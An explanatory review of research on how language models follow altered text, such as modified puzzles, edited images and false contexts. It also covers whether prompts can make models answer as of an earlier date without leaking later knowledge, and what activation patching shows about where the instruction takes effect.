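The argument "All mammals can fly. Whales are mammals. So whales can fly" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the conclusion is false. "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" is invalid, even though every statement in it is true. People tend to judge such arguments, called syllogisms, partly by whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

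*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same bias in models. On very simple inferences, both people and models were accurate, and the content made little difference. On syllogisms, both were only moderately accurate and did significantly better when the content agreed with the logic.

Later work found the bias in more settings. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, in which models choosing among several conclusions favored the plausible ones whether or not they were valid. It also cites a 2025 study by Balappanawar and colleagues that found similar effects in propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "or" and "if".

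These experiments are more relevant to the support-level reading than the riddles are. To check whether a false document supports a claim, a model has to decide what follows from the document regardless of what is true. The argument about whales requires the same kind of judgment. A model with belief bias could leave out a claim that the document supports, or add a true claim that the document doesn't support.

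However, a person can show belief bias without misreading the problem. They can understand that the first premise is that all mammals fly and still reject the conclusion.

### Problems that models know how to solve

Extended reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a changed detail, but also to reject it after detecting it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 84 modified mathematics problems and 80 modified puzzles.

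The mathematics problems came from AIME, an American school competition, and from the hardest level of the MATH500 collection. GPT-4o-mini proposed five changes to each of 220 problems. Another model, o4-mini, removed changes that made a problem contradictory or unsolvable, or that left its solution the same, and a person then removed any it had missed.

The puzzles are classics, changed to make them trivial. In the original rabbit puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces another pair every month once it matures, and the totals form the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...). In the modified version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt included an explicit statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving disks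 between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

The table gives puzzle results for four models that can run with or without extended reasoning. GPT-4o-mini compared the first 15 paragraphs of each reply with the correct solution to judge whether the reply had identified the changed condition.

| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Noticed the change, with reasoning | Correct when it noticed, with reasoning |
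|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 97.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 79.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 69.4% |

Reasoning nearly halved the accuracy of Qwen3-32B but made no difference to Gemini's. The two Qwen models detected the change almost every time but still got most of the puzzles wrong. A reply counted as detecting the change if any early step resembled the correct solution, even if the reply then rejected the right answer as too simple. So most of these errors came after the model had detected the change.

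The mathematics results look even worse. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the original AIME problems but 29.6% of the modified ones. On MATH500, it solved 85.5% of the original problems but 30.6% of the modified ones. The true gaps are probably smaller, because some of the answer keys are wrong.

Jang and colleagues give six of the mathematics problems as samples, and three have faulty keys. One key accepts $x = -1$ as a solution to an equation in which that value makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9, but

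$$\frac{2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 - 1 \cdot 4 \cdot 6}{7 \cdot 8 \cdot 9} = \frac{6}{504} = \frac{1}{84}$$

meets the same conditions and is smaller. A third gives a least value for a sum that can get as close to that value as one likes without reaching it. A model that reasons carefully loses a point on each of these problems, so the faulty keys may explain part of its apparent stubbornness. The puzzles are better evidence, since their answers are mostly obvious.

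To measure how far a model went back to the familiar problem, Jang and colleagues compared its reasoning with two written solutions, one for the original problem and one for the modified version. They turned each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \operatorname{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\big]$$

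Here $r_i$ is one of the $n$ paragraphs, $\operatorname{sim}$ measures the similarity of two texts, and the bracket equals 1 when the paragraph is closer to the original solution. $S$ is the share of the reasoning that resembles the original solution. Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40%, and then dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the share tended to grow as the reasoning went on.

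A paragraph that considers the original solution in order to reject it would still raise $S$, and $S$ doesn't count how often the final answer was the familiar one. But it does fit the pattern in the puzzles, where models often started correctly and went wrong later.

Jang and colleagues describe three ways a model's reasoning fails. In "interpretation overload", the model switches between several readings of a plain condition. In "input distrust", it treats part of the problem as a typo or translation error. In "partial instruction attention", it uses only some of the conditions, often the last or most noticeable.

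### Animals with an extra leg

Models that accept images make similar errors when they count. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about three-quarters of their answers matched what people would normally expect. They counted the altered animals' legs correctly in only 2.1% of cases.

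Vo and colleagues then told the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to "answer only based on what is visible in the image". This is very close to telling a model to use only the document, and it raised accuracy by just 1.87 percentage points, to 18.92%. Asking the models to double-check their answers added 2.7 points. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, perhaps because the models had been giving the familiar answer when they recognized the familiar scene.

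Some of the errors can't come from knowledge of the subject. Vo and colleagues also invented grids in which one cell broke the pattern, and the models counted the shapes in that cell correctly only 22.4% of the time. More than half of the wrong counts fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. The models had no memory of these grids, so a model can evidently miss an odd detail because of what surrounds it in the picture.

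In another test, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision, a small model. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy. The full model did no better than chance and gave "4" for nearly all of the five-legged animals. The information about the extra leg was available but didn't affect the answer.

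Newer models have improved, but not enough to close the gap. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered images, the models gave the usual count. They gave it more often when the edit had removed something, such as a leg, than when it had added something.

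Alzahrani and colleagues also tried warning the models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw. This raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Extended reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models they tried it on.

The higher scores aren't evidence of progress since Vo and colleagues' study, because the new images mostly involve small counts and the questions had four options. Both studies found that a general instruction to trust the image had little effect. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also found large drops on altered images, from 78.3% to 46.7% for GPT-5 and from 70.7% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even showing models the original image beside the altered one did not reliably stop them from giving the usual answer.

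### Which errors an instruction could repair

These errors have at least three possible causes, which a follow-up question can help separate. Suppose a model answers the egg riddle by saying that the last person took the basket, and the user then asks how many people took an egg. If the model replies "six", it misread the number. If it replies that the riddle has five but must mean six, it treated the change as a typo. If it replies "five", it probably read the number correctly but failed to use it. The test isn't perfect, because the second question draws attention to the number and may lead the model to correct an earlier misreading.

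Telling a model where to look can help with misreading. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that directing two open models to specific areas of an image could remove the bias.

Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 labeled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, and a hint that the next one had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy on the animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. But a user can only give such a hint after finding the unusual detail, and someone who asks for a summary of a long contract usually hasn't found it.

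An instruction seems best suited to correcting a model that treats a change as a typo, because the model is guessing what the writer meant and the writer can tell it. The guess is often reasonable, since someone who types out a famous puzzle with one odd word has probably made a mistake. Jang and colleagues tried adding three versions of a statement that the problem had no typos and that the model should follow it as written. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the modified AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the version. On MATH500 it rose from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5%. Scores on the original problems changed by less than 3 points.

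The best statement recovered 10 to 13 points with almost no downside, although the models still fell back on familiar solutions, as Jang and colleagues emphasize. Faulty answer keys may limit the possible gain on these problems. The estimates are rough, with margins of about 6 to 8 points on each score. Such a statement can also fail in the same way as the condition it is meant to protect, as the remark about the Tower of Hanoi did.

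Telling a model to follow the text adds little if it has already read the detail correctly and accepted it. When o4-mini got the same examples and hint as GPT-4.1, with labels that described the leg counts as verified, it gave the usual number of legs for 13% of the animals, down from 97%. Its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because it still couldn't count the legs.

In the mathematics problems, the difficulty was keeping track of the changed condition through a long solution. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning early raised its score on the modified AIME problems to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. To benefit from this, a user would have to know beforehand whether a problem had been modified. Asking the model to check its answer against each condition in the text may be more practical. For the egg riddle, that means counting the eggs taken from the basket,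 which would show that the stock answer leaves two behind.

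## Asking a model to answer as of an earlier date

An instruction such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023" excludes facts by date, whereas an altered riddle tests whether a model reads the text it is given. Most experiments with simulated dates test whether the model can answer as if it had never learned the later facts, although some check only whether the final answer fits the date.

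### Why forecasters want models to forget

Researchers test models' forecasting on past events so they don't have to wait for future ones, but a model may have read how those events turned out. As Li and colleagues point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the most capable models tend to have the latest training cutoffs, which leaves very few resolved questions that are new to those models. If a prompt could make a model ignore what it learned after an earlier date, researchers could use decades of old questions.

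Finance researchers have the same problem with backtests, which apply a trading or forecasting method to past data to see how well it would have worked. A backtest has look-ahead bias if the method uses information from after the date of the decision. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged this bias.

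*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) defines the goal in nearly the same terms as the ignorance-level reading. For some tasks, such as copying a company's name from a report, a fully trained model and one without later knowledge give the same answer. For others, their answers differ. In the paper's example, a model without later knowledge might label a 2007 article about housing "optimistic", while a current model might label it "negative". Even a task that seems to require only reading the text can therefore depend on knowledge of later events.

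We can test the instruction by comparing a model's results on events it was told to ignore with its results on events after its training cutoff, whose outcomes it can't have learned. If the instruction works, the model should do no better on the first group than on the second. This comparison substitutes for testing a copy of GPT-5 trained only on text up to 2007, which nobody has.

### Direct facts and their consequences

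Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that their memory ended on a certain date and to assume they had never learned anything later. They tested three kinds of knowledge. The first set had 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. The second had 303 words with new meanings, such as "TikTok", which once suggested only the sound of a clock. The third had 689 questions about outcomes that depend on an event after the cutoff, without mentioning that event.

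The average success rate was about 82.5% for direct facts and 70.0% for word meanings, but only 19.2% for the dependent outcomes.

One of the dependent questions asks for the year of the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018. The Games took place in 2021 because the COVID-19 pandemic delayed them by a year, but in 2018 the organizers had them scheduled for 2020, so 2020 is the right answer. To work this out, a model has to recognize, without any mention of it in the question, that the 2021 date depends on the pandemic, that the pandemic came after the cutoff, and that without it the original schedule would have held. For the Bitcoin question, a model only has to compare the cutoff with the date of the event it was asked about.

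Even the answer "2020" wouldn't show that a model had set its knowledge aside. A model that has learned about the postponement has also learned the original date, and can give that date as the answer someone would have given in 2018. A model with no information about the postponement would also answer "2020". The test can't distinguish the two, so it is closer to the answer-level reading.

The scoring also affects what the rates mean. For direct facts and dependent outcomes, the models chose between the real answer and the one that fitted the earlier date, so random guessing would produce the earlier one half the time. A rate of 19.2% is far below that, which suggests the models mostly stuck to the real outcome rather than being confused. For word meanings, a program counted any shift toward the older definition, however small, as a success.

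Some of the answer keys also require knowledge from after the cutoff date. One question asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, and the key lists Morocco, the original choice, as the correct answer for a model whose knowledge ends in 2009. But African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until January 2011, so a model that had read nothing written after 2009 would have to guess.

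### Stating the limit before answering

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a short step to one of these prompts, which the model completes before answering. In self-recall, the model states where its knowledge ends, for example on December 31, 2020. In question-recall, it writes one sentence of relevant facts with their years. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates. For dependent outcomes, the strict score accepts only the answer that fits the earlier date, while the lenient score accepts anything except the real outcome.

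| Prompt | Direct facts | Dependent outcomes, strict | Dependent outcomes, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 64.7% | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 71.0% | 25.1% | 28.6% |
| With self-recall | 73.5% | 64.6% | 77.2% |
| With question-recall | 68.5% | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| Self-recall, then question-recall | 74.3% | 66.4% | 74.0% |

Self-recall followed by question-recall, which adds one or two sentences, also raised the strict score from 39.0% to 58.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 61.6% to 70.2% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

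GPT-4o's starting point of 50.5% is much higher than the 14.4% that Gao and colleagues reported for the same model and prompt. Gao and colleagues offered two options and counted a success if the model changed its answer, so questions that the model already answered with "2020" without the instruction may have counted as failures. Asai and colleagues offered four options and removed those cases by keeping only the questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. For direct facts, GPT-4o instead scored higher in Gao and colleagues' study (85.5%) than in Asai and colleagues' (64.7%). The prompts can therefore be compared within each study, but not across the two.

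Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, mostly wars and battles. The model must say whether an event with a given name ever occurred, under a cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both kinds of recall. However, the correct answer is always "No", so a model that denied every event would score 100%. The test also needs events from before the cutoff, to check whether the model still answers "Yes" when it should.

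A reply can reveal later knowledge and still count as a success. In one sample reply to the Bitcoin question, with a cutoff at the end of 2020, the model wrote that El Salvador's legislature had passed the law on June 9, 2021. It then wrote that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "No". This reply clearly fails the ignorance-level reading.

Another question is about when the YouTube Partner Program launched, and the model must answer as if its memory ended in 2004, before YouTube existed. The expected answer is "Never launched". A model whose memory really ended in 2004 would have no information about YouTube, so the answer key gives credit for working out which option the examiner wants.

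### Forecasts scored against real outcomes

Li and colleagues scored probabilities against what actually happened, so they didn't need an answer key of this kind. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and gave them questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before any of the models' stated cutoffs, so the answers could have been in every model's training data, and 276 resolved after all of the cutoffs. These counts add up to 477, which is the total the paper gives in some places, but it gives 470 in another.

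They used the Brier score,

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "yes", and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 1, 2024. There was none, so it scored $(0.04 - 0)^2 = 0.0016$. It gave a 45% chance of a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025. That one did happen, so it scored $(0.45 - 1)^2 = 0.3025$. The average of the two is about 0.15.

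Without the date instruction, the models' Brier scores averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and about 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction made their forecasts on the earlier questions worse, as intended, but closed only 48% of the gap, leaving roughly 0.07 points on average. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions and only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training text repeats the results of elections and wars so often.

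The models' explanations gave little sign of this. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check them for anything a person couldn't have known on the simulated date. It found none in about 98% of the explanations, and it agreed with human checkers 94% of the time on a sample of 36. In the forecast about Russia and Ukraine, Gemini reasoned that ceasefires within a year are rare and started with an estimate of 10% to 20%. An analyst could have written that in January 2023. Gemini's final answer was 4%, and the text doesn't show whether memory of the outcome lowered it.

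Other leaks were easy to see. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' approval, which came in March 2023.

### Whether the later questions were simply harder

The gap would mean little if the later questions were harder for everyone. Li and colleagues checked this using forecasts people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. These scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so people found the two sets about equally hard. The paper compares this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but 0.13 appears to be the gap without the date instruction. With the instruction, the models' gap was about 0.07, which is a fairer comparison and still several times larger than the human gap.

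A second problem is that the human forecasts don't control for how far each question is from the simulated date. That date was always January 1, 2023, while people forecast each question soon after it opened. A question about June 2025 is two and a half years from the simulated date, and one about December 2023 is less than a year away. Even a model that fully ignored what it knew from after the simulated date should do worse on the more distant question. So some of the remaining 52% could come from distance instead of leaked knowledge.

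The best evidence against this explanation comes from questions about the last three months of 2024. Li and colleagues list GPT-5.1's cutoff as September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's as December 2024 or January 2025, so these questions were new to GPT-5.1, while DeepSeek could have read many of the answers. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. Both models had the same questions and the same simulated date, so neither difficulty nor distance can explain the difference. DeepSeek isn't a better forecaster in general, because it did worse on questions that were new to both models, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21.

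Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Growing distance from 2023 would instead have made both models' scores worsen gradually and at the same pace.

This comparison uses only two models and relies on cutoffs that may be wrong. It is strong evidence that knowledge leaked, but it doesn't show that leakage accounts for the whole 52%. A cleaner test would set the simulated date a fixed time before each question resolves.

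Some of the later questions may not have been new to every model. The ceasefire in Lebanon began on November 27, 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated cutoff of January 2025, yet Li and colleagues count it as a case of true ignorance. Mistakes like this would make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Whether reasoning models do better or worse

Findings on models that reason at length before answering seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that these models did far better on dependent outcomes. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, depending on the prompt, compared with 13% to 15% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 48% to 53%, compared with 14% to 20% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models leaked more. With the date instruction, the gap between earlier and later questions was 0.086 for three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other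 six.

Both results can be right, because the tasks depend on different abilities. The Olympics question has a definite answer that fits the earlier date, and a model that reasons well can use its knowledge of the postponement to trace what the pandemic changed and work out that answer. A forecast has no such answer to reconstruct. The model has to pick a probability that its knowledge of later events didn't influence, and a more capable model may have more of that knowledge and more ways to use it.

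The second finding is weaker because it comes from comparing small groups of models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. The comparison also counts OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as non-reasoning, although OpenAI trained them to reason.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step can lower or raise its score. In tests by Asai and colleagues, it halved GPT-4o's strict score on dependent outcomes, and they suspect that writing out the steps brings up the excluded events. The same request made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which reasons anyway. On the historical events, it raised Llama's success rate from 72.0% to 82.2%, probably because a model has to recall the date of a battle to notice that the battle came after the cutoff.

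### Leaks in financial tests

If a model correctly predicts outcomes that are very hard to foresee, knowledge of later events has probably leaked into its answers. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, asked a model to pick the winners of close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, even in races with a margin of 0.5% to 2%. They also gave a model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from the fall of 2019 and asked about each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the replies. Telling the model not to use future information did not eliminate the leaks.

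Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked it whether economic growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before that date and 98.0% of those between then and its real cutoff in October 2023. After the real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. The 40% figure can't cover more than a few quarters, but the 98.0% suggests by itself that the model was remembering, because no economist could forecast more than a decade of growth that accurately.

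They argue that lower accuracy wouldn't have proved anything either. A model might have forgotten the outcomes, or it might remember them and imitate a worse forecaster, and the answers alone can't show which. The difference matters less under the ignorance-level reading, which compares only outputs and so would accept a perfect imitation. But to recognize a perfect imitation, a researcher would need to know how an ignorant model answers the same questions. Equal average scores wouldn't be enough, because a model could get a poor score just by hedging.

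Removing names and dates from the input is a common alternative to instructing the model, but models often work out what is missing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company names, numbers, places and dates from a transcript, and GPT-4o still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from excerpts, and models could still name the company in 70% of them.

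*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and true ignorance in ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation. When a prompt asked ChatGPT to forecast as if it were a past date, its forecasts were about as good as existing benchmarks. Its real-time forecasts, made before the inflation figures existed, were largely inaccurate and out of date.

Trading results are harder to interpret. In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) let models trade five technology stocks over two half-year periods. In 2021, which their training data covered, three ordinary models beat simply holding the stocks by 14 to 21 percentage points. In late 2024, after their stated cutoffs, they did between 3 points worse and 4 points better than holding. But a simple rule of buying recent losers, which involves no memorized market data, also did 11 points worse in the second period, relative to holding the stocks.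 As *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out, market conditions also change between periods, so a drop after the cutoff can't by itself show that a model had memorized the earlier outcomes.

### Knowledge that a model does not report having

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (October 2026) most directly tests what a past date changes, because it records both a model's answer and whether the model claims to know it. Qian and colleagues collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, including inflation rates, month-end stock prices and Federal Reserve decisions. For each number, the model chose from four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, excluding numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

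One prompt asks the model to predict a figure such as inflation in June 2023. Each possible value appears in two options, one stating that the model already knows the outcome and one stating that it doesn't. A second prompt is identical except that it first tells the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023 and to answer as it would on that date.

| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, past date | Correct, no date | Correct, past date |
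|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

When given the earlier date, GPT-5 almost never claimed to know the outcomes, but its accuracy barely changed. In one sense it followed the instruction, since an analyst on May 31 wouldn't know June's inflation and should say so. But the analyst would also get many of the values wrong. DeepSeek did worse, claiming to know the outcomes more often with the date than without it.

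When GPT-5 was asked to answer as of an earlier date, its accuracy was 83% on questions about the period up to late 2024, where its measured knowledge ends, and 39% on questions about later months. It labeled 99% of its answers about the earlier period as predictions. The two periods differ, so 39% is only a rough estimate of how accurately GPT-5 predicts when it doesn't know the outcome. But only knowledge of the outcomes could plausibly explain such a large difference on questions that include the following month's stock prices.

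The models' claims about what they knew were unreliable even without a date in the prompt. In another version, Qian and colleagues asked the models to recall each value from memory, letting them say they didn't know it and add a best guess. GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of the facts. When asked for the value alone, it answered correctly for 95% of the facts it had claimed to know, but also for 61% of those it had said it didn't know. That 61% rises to 75% when only facts from the period its knowledge covers are counted.

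For example, when asked for Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, GPT-5 said it didn't know and guessed $55.51, which was correct. When told to answer as of December 31, 2020, it again said it didn't know and gave $55.51 as its prediction. In a backtest, that would count as a successful forecast.

This is why removing the facts that a model says it knows doesn't rid a backtest of everything the model knows. For GPT-5, the filter would leave 46% of the facts from before its knowledge cutoff, and the model would still answer three-quarters of those correctly. The filter works better for GPT-4o, which got 37% of the remaining pre-cutoff facts right, only slightly more than the 32% it got right after its cutoff. For Llama, accuracy on the remaining facts was close to chance, but only 22% of the facts remained.

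These results come from multiple-choice questions about one country's economy, with one reply per prompt. A model might report its knowledge more accurately when answering in its own words. GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

### Why an instruction misses this knowledge

To leave out a fact on request, a model has to identify it as one it was told to exclude. It can do this with the Bitcoin law because it connects the law with 2021. GPT-5 seems to have no comparable connection for Intel's share price. Training has made $55.51 more probable than the other three values, enough to decide a multiple-choice question, but the model doesn't treat this preference as a memory. The instruction to exclude later knowledge therefore has no effect on the preference, which is still present when the model produces its best guess for December 2020.

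Stock prices fit this explanation especially well. GPT-5's claimed knowledge covered 5% of them, but it got 59% right. The two figures were much closer for Federal Reserve decisions, which newspapers report at length.

Another possible explanation is that a model learned in training to avoid claiming exact figures, and so answers "I don't know" about numbers it could identify as memorized. The answers can't rule this out. Either way, the model's report doesn't show anyone running a backtest which answers to discard.

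Even knowledge that a model reports may have no clear date. Governments publish a first estimate of an economic statistic and then revise it, sometimes months later. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that models mix first estimates with later revisions, and mix figures for one period with those for the periods around it. A model can't remove only the later information from such a mixture. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest that missing dates in training text may explain some of the failures in their tests.

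Naming a past date can also lead a model to use what it knows about that time. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly economic data as published at the time and asked for market predictions. The prompts included the true date, no date, or a false date five and a half years away. Naming a crisis month such as October 2008 made predictions more pessimistic in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, even when the date was false and the data came from a calmer period. None of the three older models with usable results showed this effect.

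Not all of this is hindsight, since people in October 2008 already knew there was a crisis. But the date evidently led the model to draw on what it had learned about the period, which could outweigh the data in the prompt. The model may not separate what people knew at the time from what came later.

*Fake Date Tests* (2026) found something similar with US statistics from May 2021. Every model forecast higher economic growth when the prompt gave the real date than when it gave a false one, yet their explanations almost never mentioned later events.

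### Finding events that a model has not seen

If an instruction can't make a model ignore what it knows, researchers need events that aren't in the model's training data, or models trained only on older text. *WorldReasoner* (2026) leaves out any question that opened before a model's stated cutoff, because leaked answers can greatly inflate the scores of models with recent cutoffs, such as GPT-5.4.

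A model's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what it knows. Jia found that models' knowledge ended as much as eight months before the date their developers gave. Qian and colleagues found a much larger gap for Llama 3.3 70B. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, although it still claimed to know the answers for dates up to early 2023. Kong and colleagues cite other models that knew about events after their stated cutoffs.

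Researchers can also test directly whether a model has memorized each event. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the model only a company's name and a date, and measures how confidently it answers whether the share price rose or fell. A confident answer suggests that the model has memorized the outcome. An "unknown" is less informative, since GPT-5 responded that it did not know many prices that it could pick out from a list. A model may fail to recall a fact with one prompt but still use it with another.

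The safest method is to ask before anyone knows the answer. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this with economic statistics that the government hasn't yet released. *OracleProto* (2026) instead uses recent events that have already resolved. Its 300 questions have forecast dates of March 11, 2026 or later, and March 10 is the last date on which any of its models could have learned something. Even so, for one question about a race in Monaco, the result was already public on the last day from which the models could retrieve documents. Adding a newer model could make many of the questions unusable.

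## What the instruction changes inside the model

A model that answers "London" when told to use only the document may never have retrieved "Paris", or it may have retrieved "Paris" and then given the document's answer instead. The reply is the same either way, so researchers look for the difference in the numbers the model computes before it writes anything.

The difference matters mainly for the ignorance-level reading, because a fact that the network retrieves and withholds can still affect what else it writes.

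### Layers, heads and activation patching

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, which several of these experiments use, has 32 layers. Each layer adds two things to the list at every position:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the list at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention term $a_i^{\ell}$ brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward term $m_i^{\ell}$ transforms the information at a single position. Each layer's attention is divided into units called heads, which can each draw on different earlier words. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the next token.

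Researchers call these internal values activations. In activation patching, they save some activations from a run on one prompt and substitute them for the matching ones in a run on a second prompt. Suppose the first prompt normally leads to "Paris" and the second to "London". If the second run now ends in "Paris", the substituted activations were enough to change the answer. The result is easiest to interpret when the prompts differ in only one respect.

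### A single number that changes the answer

Minder and colleagues built pairs of prompts that have the same false context and the same question but different instructions. One prompt tells the model to consider only the context, and the other tells it to ignore the context. Most of the contexts were paragraphs that a language model had written to support a false claim, such as that a Finnish artist was a Tunisian citizen.

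The score, pair accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model obeys both instructions, so a model that always answers "London" scores zero. A model that obeys each instruction 90% of the time would score 81% if its errors on the two were independent.

The ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored well below 73%. It reached about 88% with ten worked examples in the prompt, and about 90% after further training on 2,048 examples. The trained model did somewhat worse on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, and much worse on arithmetic. One arithmetic context included the statement 5 = 9, so the answer to (5 + 1)/2 changed from 3 to 5.

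Minder and colleagues then searched the trained model for the layers where the instruction has its effect. They patched only the attention output at the final position. Testing every combination of 32 layers would have taken more than four billion trials, so they first looked for one unbroken block of layers that was enough to make the other answer likely. They then added any later layers that made that answer less likely again.

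Copying the attention output of layers 12 to 16 from the "ignore" run into the "follow" run was enough to change the answer from the one in the context to the remembered one. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect.

They next asked whether a single number could do the same. The list at the final position after layer 16, $h$, can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the position of $h$ along that direction is one number, $u^\top h$. Replacing it with a chosen value $c$ gives

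$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

and leaves everything else about $h$ unchanged. Minder and colleagues trained $u$ so that swapping this number between the two runs of a pair would swap the answers. Then they removed the instruction from the prompt altogether and set $c$ to 6 for the context's answer or −6 for the remembered one.

The specially trained model got 83% of pairs right this way, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The ordinary chat model, which had no training on the task, got 73%, much better than with the written instruction. So some of its failures to obey probably came from how it processed the instruction, since it could give either answer once this number was set correctly. The result also shows that the extra training didn't create the direction from nothing.

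Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, models scored higher when the two instructions produced more widely separated values of this number, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the written instruction normally works by setting the number. It may also work in other ways, because setting the number directly in the trained model did worse than giving the written instruction.

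### Whether the choice comes before the answers

According to Minder and colleagues, a model doing this task must at least extract an answer from memory, extract one from the context, and decide which to give. They don't specify the order of these steps. The patching results suggest that, at least at the final position, the model decides before both answers are ready.

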